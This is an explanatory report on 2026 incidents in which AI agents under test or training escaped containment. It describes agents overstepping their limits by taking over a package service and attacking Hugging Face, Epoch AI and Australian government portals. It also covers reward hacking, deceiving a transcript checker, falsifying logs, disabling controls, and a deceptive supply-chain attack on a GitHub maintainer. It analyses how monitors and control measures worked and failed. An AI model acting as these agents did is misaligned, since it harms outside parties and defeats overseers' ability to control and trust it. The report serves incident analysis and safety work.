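On 20 April an agent wrote a file to the package service, the earliest such file that OpenAI found in its later investigation. Nothing in the company's account suggests that anyone noticed at the time. The agents needed the service only to install software, so an alert on any file they wrote there could have exposed the gap early.

On 8 May, a training task referred an agent to online files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to get online through the package service, but left a file there. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents did this using the credential OpenAI had given them, without needing a software flaw.

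On 26 May agents used the service to reach the internet for the first time. Around then, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission. The team could have asked researchers to stop the training runs or security staff to close the route to the internet. OpenAI has not said which team it was, what the team did next or whom it told. Almost six weeks later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board.

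On the same day, agents in a run with limited web access used publicly exposed keys belonging to Hugging Face users to post material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July break-in.

### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package service. The next day a security monitoring tool alerted staff to network scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

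Knight Capital's staff generally did not read their warning e-mails, but OpenAI's responders investigated their alert and understood much of it. They could have stopped the run, though this would have delayed an evaluation. OpenAI has not explained why they let it continue. Agents are supposed to hack in ExploitGym, so scanning and odd connections may have looked normal. The responders may also not have known the most serious facts. According to OpenAI, staff first found the administrator access on 5 July, and it is unclear whether the on-call staff had heard about the internet access in May.

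This makes the decision easier to understand. One group knew in May that agents had got online, another knew in June that they were cooperating and moving through the network, and nobody seems to have connected the two findings. Staff could have followed a rule to stop any run whose agents left their assigned environment without knowing about both.

### The outage and the restart

The agents kept control of the service for another week. Late on 4 July their heavy use made it unavailable. Responders who looked into the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised user, new programs and altered settings, and concluded that someone had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They discovered the takeover nine days after it happened, and only because the agents had overloaded the service.

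A rebuilt service went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than six hours after OpenAI opened a security incident. Staff removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known vulnerable paths and restricted the requests agents could make. They reported the vulnerability to JFrog that day, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

By this point OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken over a shared service, and they had options other than abandoning the tests. OpenAI could have kept ExploitGym off until staff had reviewed the old service's records, or run it without the package service. It could also have started with a few agents and watched them, as in a staged release. Instead it launched several large ExploitGym experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, many of which ran for days. That figure comes from *Brief independent investigation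 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out at OpenAI's invitation.

The repair dealt with the flaws that staff had found, but a very large number of agents, all told to look for vulnerabilities, were still connected to the same complicated software. Agents were online again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined. The first outside page they reached was a public list of software bugs. Staff could have caught this by watching the rebuilt service for connections unrelated to installing packages, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed.

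### The break-in and the week after it

By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board. On 10 July one of them found publicly exposed keys to Hugging Face accounts and shared them there. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, more than three days after agents got back online, they first obtained internal information from Hugging Face's servers. By 13 July they had run their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI could have ended most of the attack at any time by stopping ExploitGym, but in its account it mentions no alert during these days.

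Many of the agents, including all the attack's main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think an outside process probably ended the runs, because so many stopped at once. OpenAI's timeline lists no decision to end them. The attack had already weakened, perhaps by luck, when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The Stack quotes its description of "many thousands of individual actions across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI could also have searched its own network records for traffic to Hugging Face. Its responders had cleaned up after a takeover by agents less than two weeks earlier, and a swarm of short-lived sandboxes resembles a large evaluation.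 That connection is easier to make in hindsight, and staff who believed the rebuild had closed the route had little reason to look.

An alert about activity separate from the Hugging Face attack finally led OpenAI to the answer. By 19 July, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems as well. The monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

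On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package service. Seven days after the attack had ended, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the intruders, and it said so publicly on 21 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration.

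OpenAI then had to find every copy of the models involved. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the main model's family, but they later found another version in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Tasks that no model had solved

The test's design gave agents a reason to look for a way out. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them in OpenAI's evaluations. Those 198 were 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

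OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. It had given some agents far larger budgets than its public products allow, to measure the models' maximum ability. The effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate because agents stop once they solve their task, so those with impossible tasks keep working until their budgets run out.

An unsolved task may be impossible or just too hard for current models. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the vulnerability the task specifies. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above OpenAI's figure of 198. Part of the gap may exist because OpenAI's version of the benchmark accepted a correct answer however the agent had obtained it, so agents may have "solved" some impossible tasks by cheating.

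The agents had instructions to use only the specified vulnerability and a warning that any other approach would fail. After reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they assumed that a second program would check their transcripts. They did not know that OpenAI had never switched this checker on. Within hours of setting up the main board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer for any task. They could have scored full marks by submitting those answers, but they tried to deceive the checker instead.

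Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this checker worked. OpenAI says they simply wanted to find the solutions online. Both explanations describe reward hacking, or scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. But the first involves another operator error, because OpenAI's instructions, like Anthropic's prompt about the missing internet connection, described a control that did not exist. If the agents had known that nobody would check, they might not have attacked Hugging Face, although OpenAI would then have recorded meaningless perfect scores.

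Removing the 198 tasks would have taken away much of the agents' motive, but only unsolved tasks can show developers whether a new model can do what no earlier model could. A smaller change would be to let agents give up without penalty, an option that Anthropic's research model used in every rerun. OpenAI's report describes no such option for its agents, and its plan of action does not propose one.

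### What training had rewarded

The main model in the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns to repeat whatever earns a reward.

Some of those rewards went to the wrong behaviour. One training task asked an agent to recreate software that it could test but not see. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. Another task required a social media post to show a particular time, although the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

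Broken tasks made this worse. OpenAI says that with a very large number of tasks, unstable equipment and small misconfigurations make it hard to ensure that agents can solve each one as intended. When an expected tool is missing, an agent that gives up gets no reward, but one that probes its surroundings sometimes does. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over time in one training run that contributed to the main model. Agents left each other unauthorised messages at a fairly steady rate, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

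The internal team's sighting in May therefore mattered for training as well as security. OpenAI says it trained its new research models in May and June, when the message board and the route to the internet were both available. Each week the runs continued, the model had more chances to earn rewards by using them. The rebuild on 6 July erased the old messages but could not remove anything the model had learned, and two days later its agents found a different way to leave notes.

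This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not tested it by training a comparable model without the faulty rewards. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. That share does not show whether Sol was less likely to join, because Wijk and colleagues do not report how many agents each model ran.

Some people at OpenAI may have expected trouble. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* relays a press report that OpenAI had received warnings about its training methods. The Stack attributes that report to the Financial Times. Unnamed people said that earlier tests had shown models escaping their environments. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, an anonymous employee told TIME much the same and added that staff always try to patch the holes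 but cannot patch everything. None of these accounts identifies who gave or received the warnings, so they are weaker evidence than the dated events in OpenAI's report.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did so.

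OpenAI's staff could not have counted on the agents to warn them. The investigators do not describe a channel for agents to raise doubts, so there may not have been one.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed with the company to examine seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The study did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. It therefore cannot settle whether on-call staff should have stopped the run on 27 June or whether OpenAI restarted too soon. It also excludes May, when the first message board appeared, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

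The investigators gained better access as they asked for more. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When they tried to trace messages back to the agents that wrote them, the results suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI ran its own check and estimated that they had roughly 30 percent of it. For the third visit, the company provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators then traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their data. If they had stopped after two visits, they would have missed much of what happened, including that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

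The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They report that Sol made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing and could have misled them without their noticing. The counts of 1,200 and 700 are probably about right, because the investigators could check participation against the messages. Their account of the agents' motives depends more on which examples Sol chose.

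OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the study. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the removals noted in the text. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

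### Objections to the design and the monitoring

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, in The Stack, Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, called the agents' access to the package service "entirely unnecessary". He said agents should ask a person or another agent for the packages they need, then collect them from a read-only location. He also thought the environment should have had no route out, and pointed to hardware that lets data travel in only one direction.

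OpenAI did not answer The Stack's questions about its sandboxes and monitoring. It later removed Artifactory from that research environment altogether, which partly supports Keirstead. Having people approve packages for tens of thousands of agents would be slow, but OpenAI could have loaded the common ones in advance. A fixed, read-only collection would also have left agents nowhere to write messages. Restricting the credential alone might not have been enough, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents could post on the July board with only the permissions needed to install software.

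Keirstead also said that there seemed to be no monitoring of the environment beyond a record of the models' output. OpenAI's report, published a month later, shows that this was an overstatement, because security tools that watched the machines and the network raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. OpenAI also had a program that monitored its models' reasoning, but the program focused on staff using coding agents and gave less attention to research workloads. That fits the account of four people who, according to The Decoder, told Reuters that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

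Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also judged the monitoring inadequate, because it did not show the researchers running the evaluation what their agents were doing. She noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents, and the company did not respond to her question about this. Wijk and colleagues summarise the instructions, but without the full text outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had told the agents to stay off other organisations' systems. Anthropic's experience suggests that such an instruction would have helped but not been enough.

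OpenAI's main response to criticism of the missed warnings is one sentence in its report, where it concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The appeal to hindsight is fair for the stray file of 20 April, which meant little by itself. It is less convincing for 26 May, when a team saw agents using the internet in runs where OpenAI had forbidden it, because the team could have recognised this as a containment failure without knowing about Hugging Face.

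### What the safeguards would have caught

OpenAI has published estimates of how four safeguards would have performed. It used none of them in the July tests, although it could have used some without spoiling the results.

| Safeguard | OpenAI's estimate | Could the tests have used it? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking | They would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe | No, because blocking the work would hide the ability that the test measures |
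| The prompt and harness of Codex, its coding product | They can cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to under 1 percent of the usual rate | Probably, since a prompt that sets limits does not stop an agent from attempting its task |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested | Probably, if it blocked only actions outside the task |
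| A monitor that reads the agents' reasoning | It would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in | Yes, because reading the reasoning does not interfere with the task |

OpenAI calls its results for the Codex prompt and the reviewing model preliminary. It built the test behind the Codex figure after the incident. Even a hundredfold reduction could leave some attacks when tens of thousands of agents are running, and agents on a shared board can pass one success on to all the others. OpenAI does not say whether its test included such a board.

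The claim about the monitor is the most important, because this safeguard could have run during the July tests without affecting them. There was probably something for a monitor to find. Wijk and colleagues quote an agent whose reasoning read "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Agents had reached the internet more than three days before they first obtained anything from Hugging Face's servers, and by then the main message board had existed for more than two days. A monitor would not have had to be especially quick to give a day's warning.

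But the claim is retrospective, and OpenAI is its only source. METR and Redwood could not check it because OpenAI's repairs were outside their scope. OpenAI has not published the test behind the claim, the exact activity that would have triggered the alert, or how many false alarms the monitor raises. It does say it used hindsight to make its reviews of past runs better at detecting this kind of behaviour. If it improved the monitor the same way, replaying the incident tested the monitor on a case its designers already knew. A fairer test would use incidents they had never seen.

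False alarms could be a serious problem in a hacking test, where agents constantly discuss exploits, passwords and ways around obstacles. A monitor has to pick out the few agents that have started pursuing the wrong target. If it sent staff hundreds of harmless alerts a day, they might start to treat a real one as routine.

The agents also falsified records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of their set, though only in small trials. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both can be true if the monitors use different records from those the investigators received, but neither source explains the discrepancy. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, which supports monitoring that reasoning, at least for these models.

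Even a timely alert would have relied on staff to act. On 27 June staff received an alert, identified the message board and let the run continue. On 19 July they took more than five hours to begin stopping it. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If that rule had been in force on 27 June, that day's alert might have been enough to stop the run two weeks before the break-in.

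## Tests run on the open internet on purpose: the UK AI Security Institute and Trajectory Labs, 2026

AISI, the British government body that tests advanced models, and Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, deliberately put their agents on the internet, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both meant to keep theirs off it. In July 2026 an agent in an AISI test tried to trick a real programmer into accepting malicious code. In October agents run by Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, and impersonated its staff.

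### What an open network leaves in place

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute wanted to measure what models can do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, including internet access. Its agents also needed the connection to download tools. An evaluator that cuts the connection may underestimate a model by mistaking a failure caused by a missing tool for a lack of ability.

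A test that only needs to download tools does not require open internet access, since the operator can load them in advance or allow connections to a few chosen sites. These restrictions make it harder to imitate an attacker, who can search for anything and visit any site the search turns up. An evaluator could build a simulated internet instead, but that takes work, and a model may notice that it is fake.

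Once the network is open, the operator can still tell the agent where it may go, watch where it goes and stop it. Instructions work only if the model follows them. Monitoring is harder than on a closed network, where any outside connection is a sign of trouble, because staff have to tell forbidden connections from permitted ones. Staff can stop a run quickly, but they cannot take back a message that a stranger has already read.

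### AISI's 122 runs

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range, a simulated network on which agents practise hacking, with a new one. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. Between 25 and 28 July agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. The figures AISI published give this split:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
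|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

The agents' task was to retrieve protected data from the simulated network. AISI had not told them to keep away from outside systems or to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access or information). AISI says it was not clear that earlier models needed such instructions.

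AISI also made a mistake in the prompt for a number of runs, which led agents to believe wrongly that they could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. The mistake doesn't fully explain why agents went beyond that scope, because they also did so in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

### The approach to the maintainer

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Each project's maintainers decide which changes to accept. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), describes how the Mythos 5 agent decided to try a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people use.

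The agent researched the maintainers of a public project and submitted a change containing malicious code. It then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. According to Scientific American, AISI called this the clearest case it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

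The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent other people messages and files for them or their AI coding tools to run. One member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it only in a purpose-built isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The maintainer still had to deal with malicious code and invented colleagues in a test nobody had told them about.

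One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove the messages, whereas OpenAI's agents had exchanged notes on a service that OpenAI ran and could rebuild.

### The alert of 28 July

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change. AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines. Nine days earlier, OpenAI's responders had taken more than five hours to begin stopping ExploitGym.

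The activity had begun on 25 July, so AISI took longer to notice the problem than to respond to it. Commentary by mtslive in *Look at Them, Dancing* puts the end of the evaluation at 11 p.m. on 27 July, 12 hours before the alert, which would mean the main test was over before anyone tried to stop it. But AISI dates some of the activity to 28 July and says it terminated runs after the alert, so the two timelines do not quite fit.

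mtslive still thinks AISI did much better than OpenAI and Anthropic, which connected their own models with break-ins only after Hugging Face disclosed an attack. AISI also had the harder job, because its agents were supposed to be online and outside traffic was not suspicious in itself.

The detection was partly luck, because the agent's use of Tor set off the alert while its fake identities and messages to strangers did not. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran, so an agent that contacted the maintainer over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against relying on detection after the fact.

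AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after the alert. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation made a disclosure the same day.

### Telling the model that the target is real

AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that AISI repeatedly gave Mythos 5 information that its targets were real people unconnected with the evaluation, and the model continued. When AISI asked whether continuing would cause harm, the model often acknowledged the risk and then continued. In its reasoning, the model frequently treated real targets as simulated.

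Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 percent of replays, while three other models did so in between 0 and 13 percent. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". Anthropic added that its newer models are less likely to take such destructive actions.

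Despite these results, a ban in the original prompt might still have worked. The replays started partway through a run, and telling a model that a person is real is different from forbidding it to contact that person. In Anthropic's study of the Irregular incidents, a direct prohibition stopped Claude Opus 4.7 in every rerun. But the large difference between Mythos 5 and the other models is a problem for anyone who relies on instructions to contain a new model.

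### Why 10 in 122 is not a product failure rate

Ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent. As Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out, AISI had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards to find the models' maximum ability, so the figure does not describe how ordinary products behave. AISI says the models are not commercially available in the configurations it tested.

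The figure also depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 21 percent of the Mythos 5 runs and 3 percent of the Sol runs, so a different mix would have produced a different total. The runs were not independent either. Some agents used what earlier agents had left on GitHub, so one agent's misconduct may have made another's more likely. All the runs came from a single evaluation, and some had a faulty prompt. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

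### An order never to give up

Trajectory Labs ran a test much closer to ordinary use to see whether agents would take unauthorised actions when given an impossible task. It used Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had released a week earlier according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026), and left the model's built-in protections on. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that the agents had to obtain the official answers to ten problems from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, but the problems did not exist. Trajectory Labs repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up.

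The right response was to report that there were no such problems, but the order did not allow stopping there. Anthropic had tried the opposite with its research model, giving it a way to exit without penalty. OpenAI's test put agents under similar pressure without such an explicit order. Redwood Research found that the first message on the agents' July board was a request for help with an impossible task.

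An earlier benchmark, PropensityBench, gives some evidence on how pressure affects agents. It offers a model a safe method that keeps failing and a harmful one that works (Sehwag and Siegel, *Crumbling Under Pressure*, 2025). On average, models chose the harmful method 18.6 percent of the time without added pressure and 46.9 percent under pressure. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate without pressure, 2.2 percent, but reached 10.5 percent under maximum pressure and 40.3 percent when the researchers also gave the harmful tool an innocent name.

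The benchmark used simulated settings and older models, and its forms of pressure differed from Trajectory Labs' order, but its results make it plausible that the order contributed to what happened. Measuring how much would require running the same impossible task with agents that were free to stop. AISI's agents were persistent too, although AISI does not list any such order among the causes it gives.

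Trajectory Labs never told the agents to break into a website or pose as anyone's employees. But it designed the task to test whether they would misbehave, so it had good reason to close the network before starting.

### Forty agents on a live website

On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live site for administrators' passwords and private records of FrontierMath evaluations. Epoch AI noticed the activity and opened an "agent hotline" where the agents could write to its staff. AndreyEx (2026), a Russian technology site, reports that over three hours Epoch AI received 487 messages and 36,411 requests to a test endpoint (an address for automated requests) that it had set up as a decoy. In some messages agents claimed to be real Epoch AI employees, and in others engineers or auditors who needed the results.

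The requests came at more than three a second, which probably made the agents easy to notice. A single agent working slowly might have been harder to notice. Epoch AI also found more than 200 attempts to open the FrontierMath records and an attempt to manipulate its database. Epoch AI says in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) that the agents accessed no private data.

Epoch AI noticed the attack while it was happening and could block traffic to its own site, but only Trajectory Labs could stop the agents. Trajectory Labs found out afterwards by rereading the agents' transcripts, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, and told Epoch AI the next morning.

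Epoch AI could not independently confirm which model was involved, because the requests and messages it saw do not reliably identify the model that produced them. Trajectory Labs, which ran the agents and was in a position to know, identified the model as Gemini. Any conclusion about Google's safeguards therefore depends on Trajectory Labs' word. Accounts also differ on the number of agents. Punto Informatico gives 80 for the test, which would be compatible with about 40 on the first day if others joined later.

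AISI's models were not commercially available in the form it tested. Trajectory Labs used a released model with its protections on, and any customer could write a prompt that forbids giving up. Its test is therefore better evidence than AISI's of how a deployed product might behave, but it does not provide a failure rate either, because the researchers built the task to provoke misbehaviour.

### The local copy

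After Trajectory Labs reported the activity, the two organisations agreed to move the experiment to a local copy of Epoch AI's website. But the agents still had internet access, and Trajectory Labs had redirected them to the copy without removing every route to the original. On 23 October it found that some agents had realised the site was a copy and returned to the live one. It blocked the routes they had used, but agents found others, at one point reaching the live site's public pages through an outside service.

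Trajectory Labs kept adding to a list of forbidden routes. An allowlist naming only the copy would have been safer, provided the company also checked any shared services it left available. Its agents exchanged messages through a shared package cache, much as OpenAI's had.

Epoch AI agreed to take part in more tests from 26 October, knowing that the agents would be online. The agents sent more than 65,000 further requests to the decoy and again impersonated staff. Trajectory Labs then moved to environments with no internet connection and gave the agents a fake control that appeared to block their access. The agents disabled it in all three completed runs, though AndreyEx notes that this did not mean they had broken any real isolation. GeekWeek reports that the company suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

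Trajectory Labs admitted that it had run the experiment without Epoch AI's consent and had relied too heavily on the model's built-in safeguards, according to IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控*. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, adds that a manager's medical leave left a gap in oversight. The company should have had someone else ready to supervise the agents. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that the company now recommends strictly isolated environments even for tests unrelated to hacking.

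### Realism and the people outside the test

The best argument for testing models with open internet access is that attackers have it. A government that tests models only offline may be surprised by what they can do online. AISI also argues that it exists to discover this kind of behaviour before more capable models are widely deployed. Its incident did reveal something its staff had not expected.

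This argument does not require access as wide as AISI allowed. AISI could have measured whether a model can break into a simulated network without letting it open GitHub accounts or write to strangers. AISI says it used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, which suggests it could have used them in this one. It attributes the wide access to a judgement made for earlier models, which it did not revisit quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time, and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

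A real connection may also add less realism than evaluators hope. Mythos 5 often treated real targets as simulated, so AISI exposed outsiders to a real attack without ensuring that the model believed the situation was real. Some agents in Trajectory Labs' test recognised that they were working in a copy. A model may therefore behave differently than it would in ordinary use, whether the network is live or imitated.

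Sealed tests can reveal much of the same misconduct. Kumari reports that AISI found other models carrying out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulated tests. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs when Anthropic gave it tasks it could not complete without escaping. A defender of open testing could reply that researchers build such simulations around behaviour they already know about, and that AISI had not foreseen an attack on a maintainer. That is a reason to allow some closely supervised live access, with limits on whom the agent can contact.

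Epoch AI has proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. The tests that began on 26 October show that an organisation can agree to be a target, but its consent covers only its own systems. An agent on the open internet can choose another target, as AISI's agent did when it picked a GitHub project, and evaluators cannot ask permission from people the agent has not yet chosen. Consent therefore protects outsiders only if the network also confines the agent to the organisations that consented.

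## Training and internal use that reached outsiders, and how late it was found

AISI and Trajectory Labs were testing for hacking or misconduct when their agents targeted strangers. Developers also connect agents to the internet for ordinary work, such as looking up statistics or filling in forms, and in 2026 some of those agents also got into other people's systems. In June an OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Australia's public health insurance system. In July an Anthropic model sent police in Philadelphia a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Each agency learned of the incident about twelve weeks later from the company responsible.

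### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI was running an unreleased model in an internal environment for training and evaluation. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, an agent had to find public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria. It had trouble getting the figures, and on 18 June it took unauthorised steps and reached non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. There it ran commands, read internal files, credentials and statistics, and saved files of its own.

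OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw medical records or data about individual patients. But the credentials and saved files make this more serious than opening a page that should have been private. An agent that can write to a server may be able to damage it, and the portal's owner has to assume that any credential the agent read is compromised.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". He also suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites. Better protection would probably have helped, but the agency could not have known that an AI agent would try to break in while researching a question. OpenAI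 had set the task and controlled the agent's access to the internet.

### What each side knew

Neither side knew about the breach for at least six weeks. OpenAI found it in August, when staff were reviewing training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a publicly listed address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

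At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the agency might never have found the breach by itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also quotes an explanation that staff thought of the breach "as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

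The second explanation accounts for why OpenAI wrote to a general inbox instead of a minister's office, but not for the delay, since an engineer can write to another engineer on the day of the discovery. The first is easier to defend, because a company that sends warnings about problems it only half understands will get some of them wrong, and the recipients may waste days on a false alarm. But waiting was risky here, because only the Australian side could replace the credentials or search the portal for the files the agent had left. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to send its e-mail, depending on when in August it found the breach. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now believes it is better to inform people even with partial information.

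OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Kwon said the company knew of no others.

### Posts on a German wiki

The Medicare breach came to light through OpenAI's own records, but outsiders were the first to publish another case. In May, OpenAI agents working on timed web-retrieval tasks found that they could write to DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, although OpenAI had meant them only to read the web. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that they used it as a message board and kept posting after the administrator started deleting their pages. DSEWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI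 to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

The researchers published their report on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had kept quiet for weeks, so late discovery explains only part of the delay in disclosure.

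Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that the agents had used more than ten websites besides the wiki for unauthorised messages. It drew on data Reuters had reviewed and six independent investigations, and added that the behaviour did not amount to hacking. A letter of 9 September from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was harsher and described a "more sprawling and significant campaign" to evade safeguards than the company had disclosed. The senator was right that the activity went further than OpenAI had said, but "campaign" implies a common plan, which the number of websites cannot establish.

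### Federal websites and the September pause

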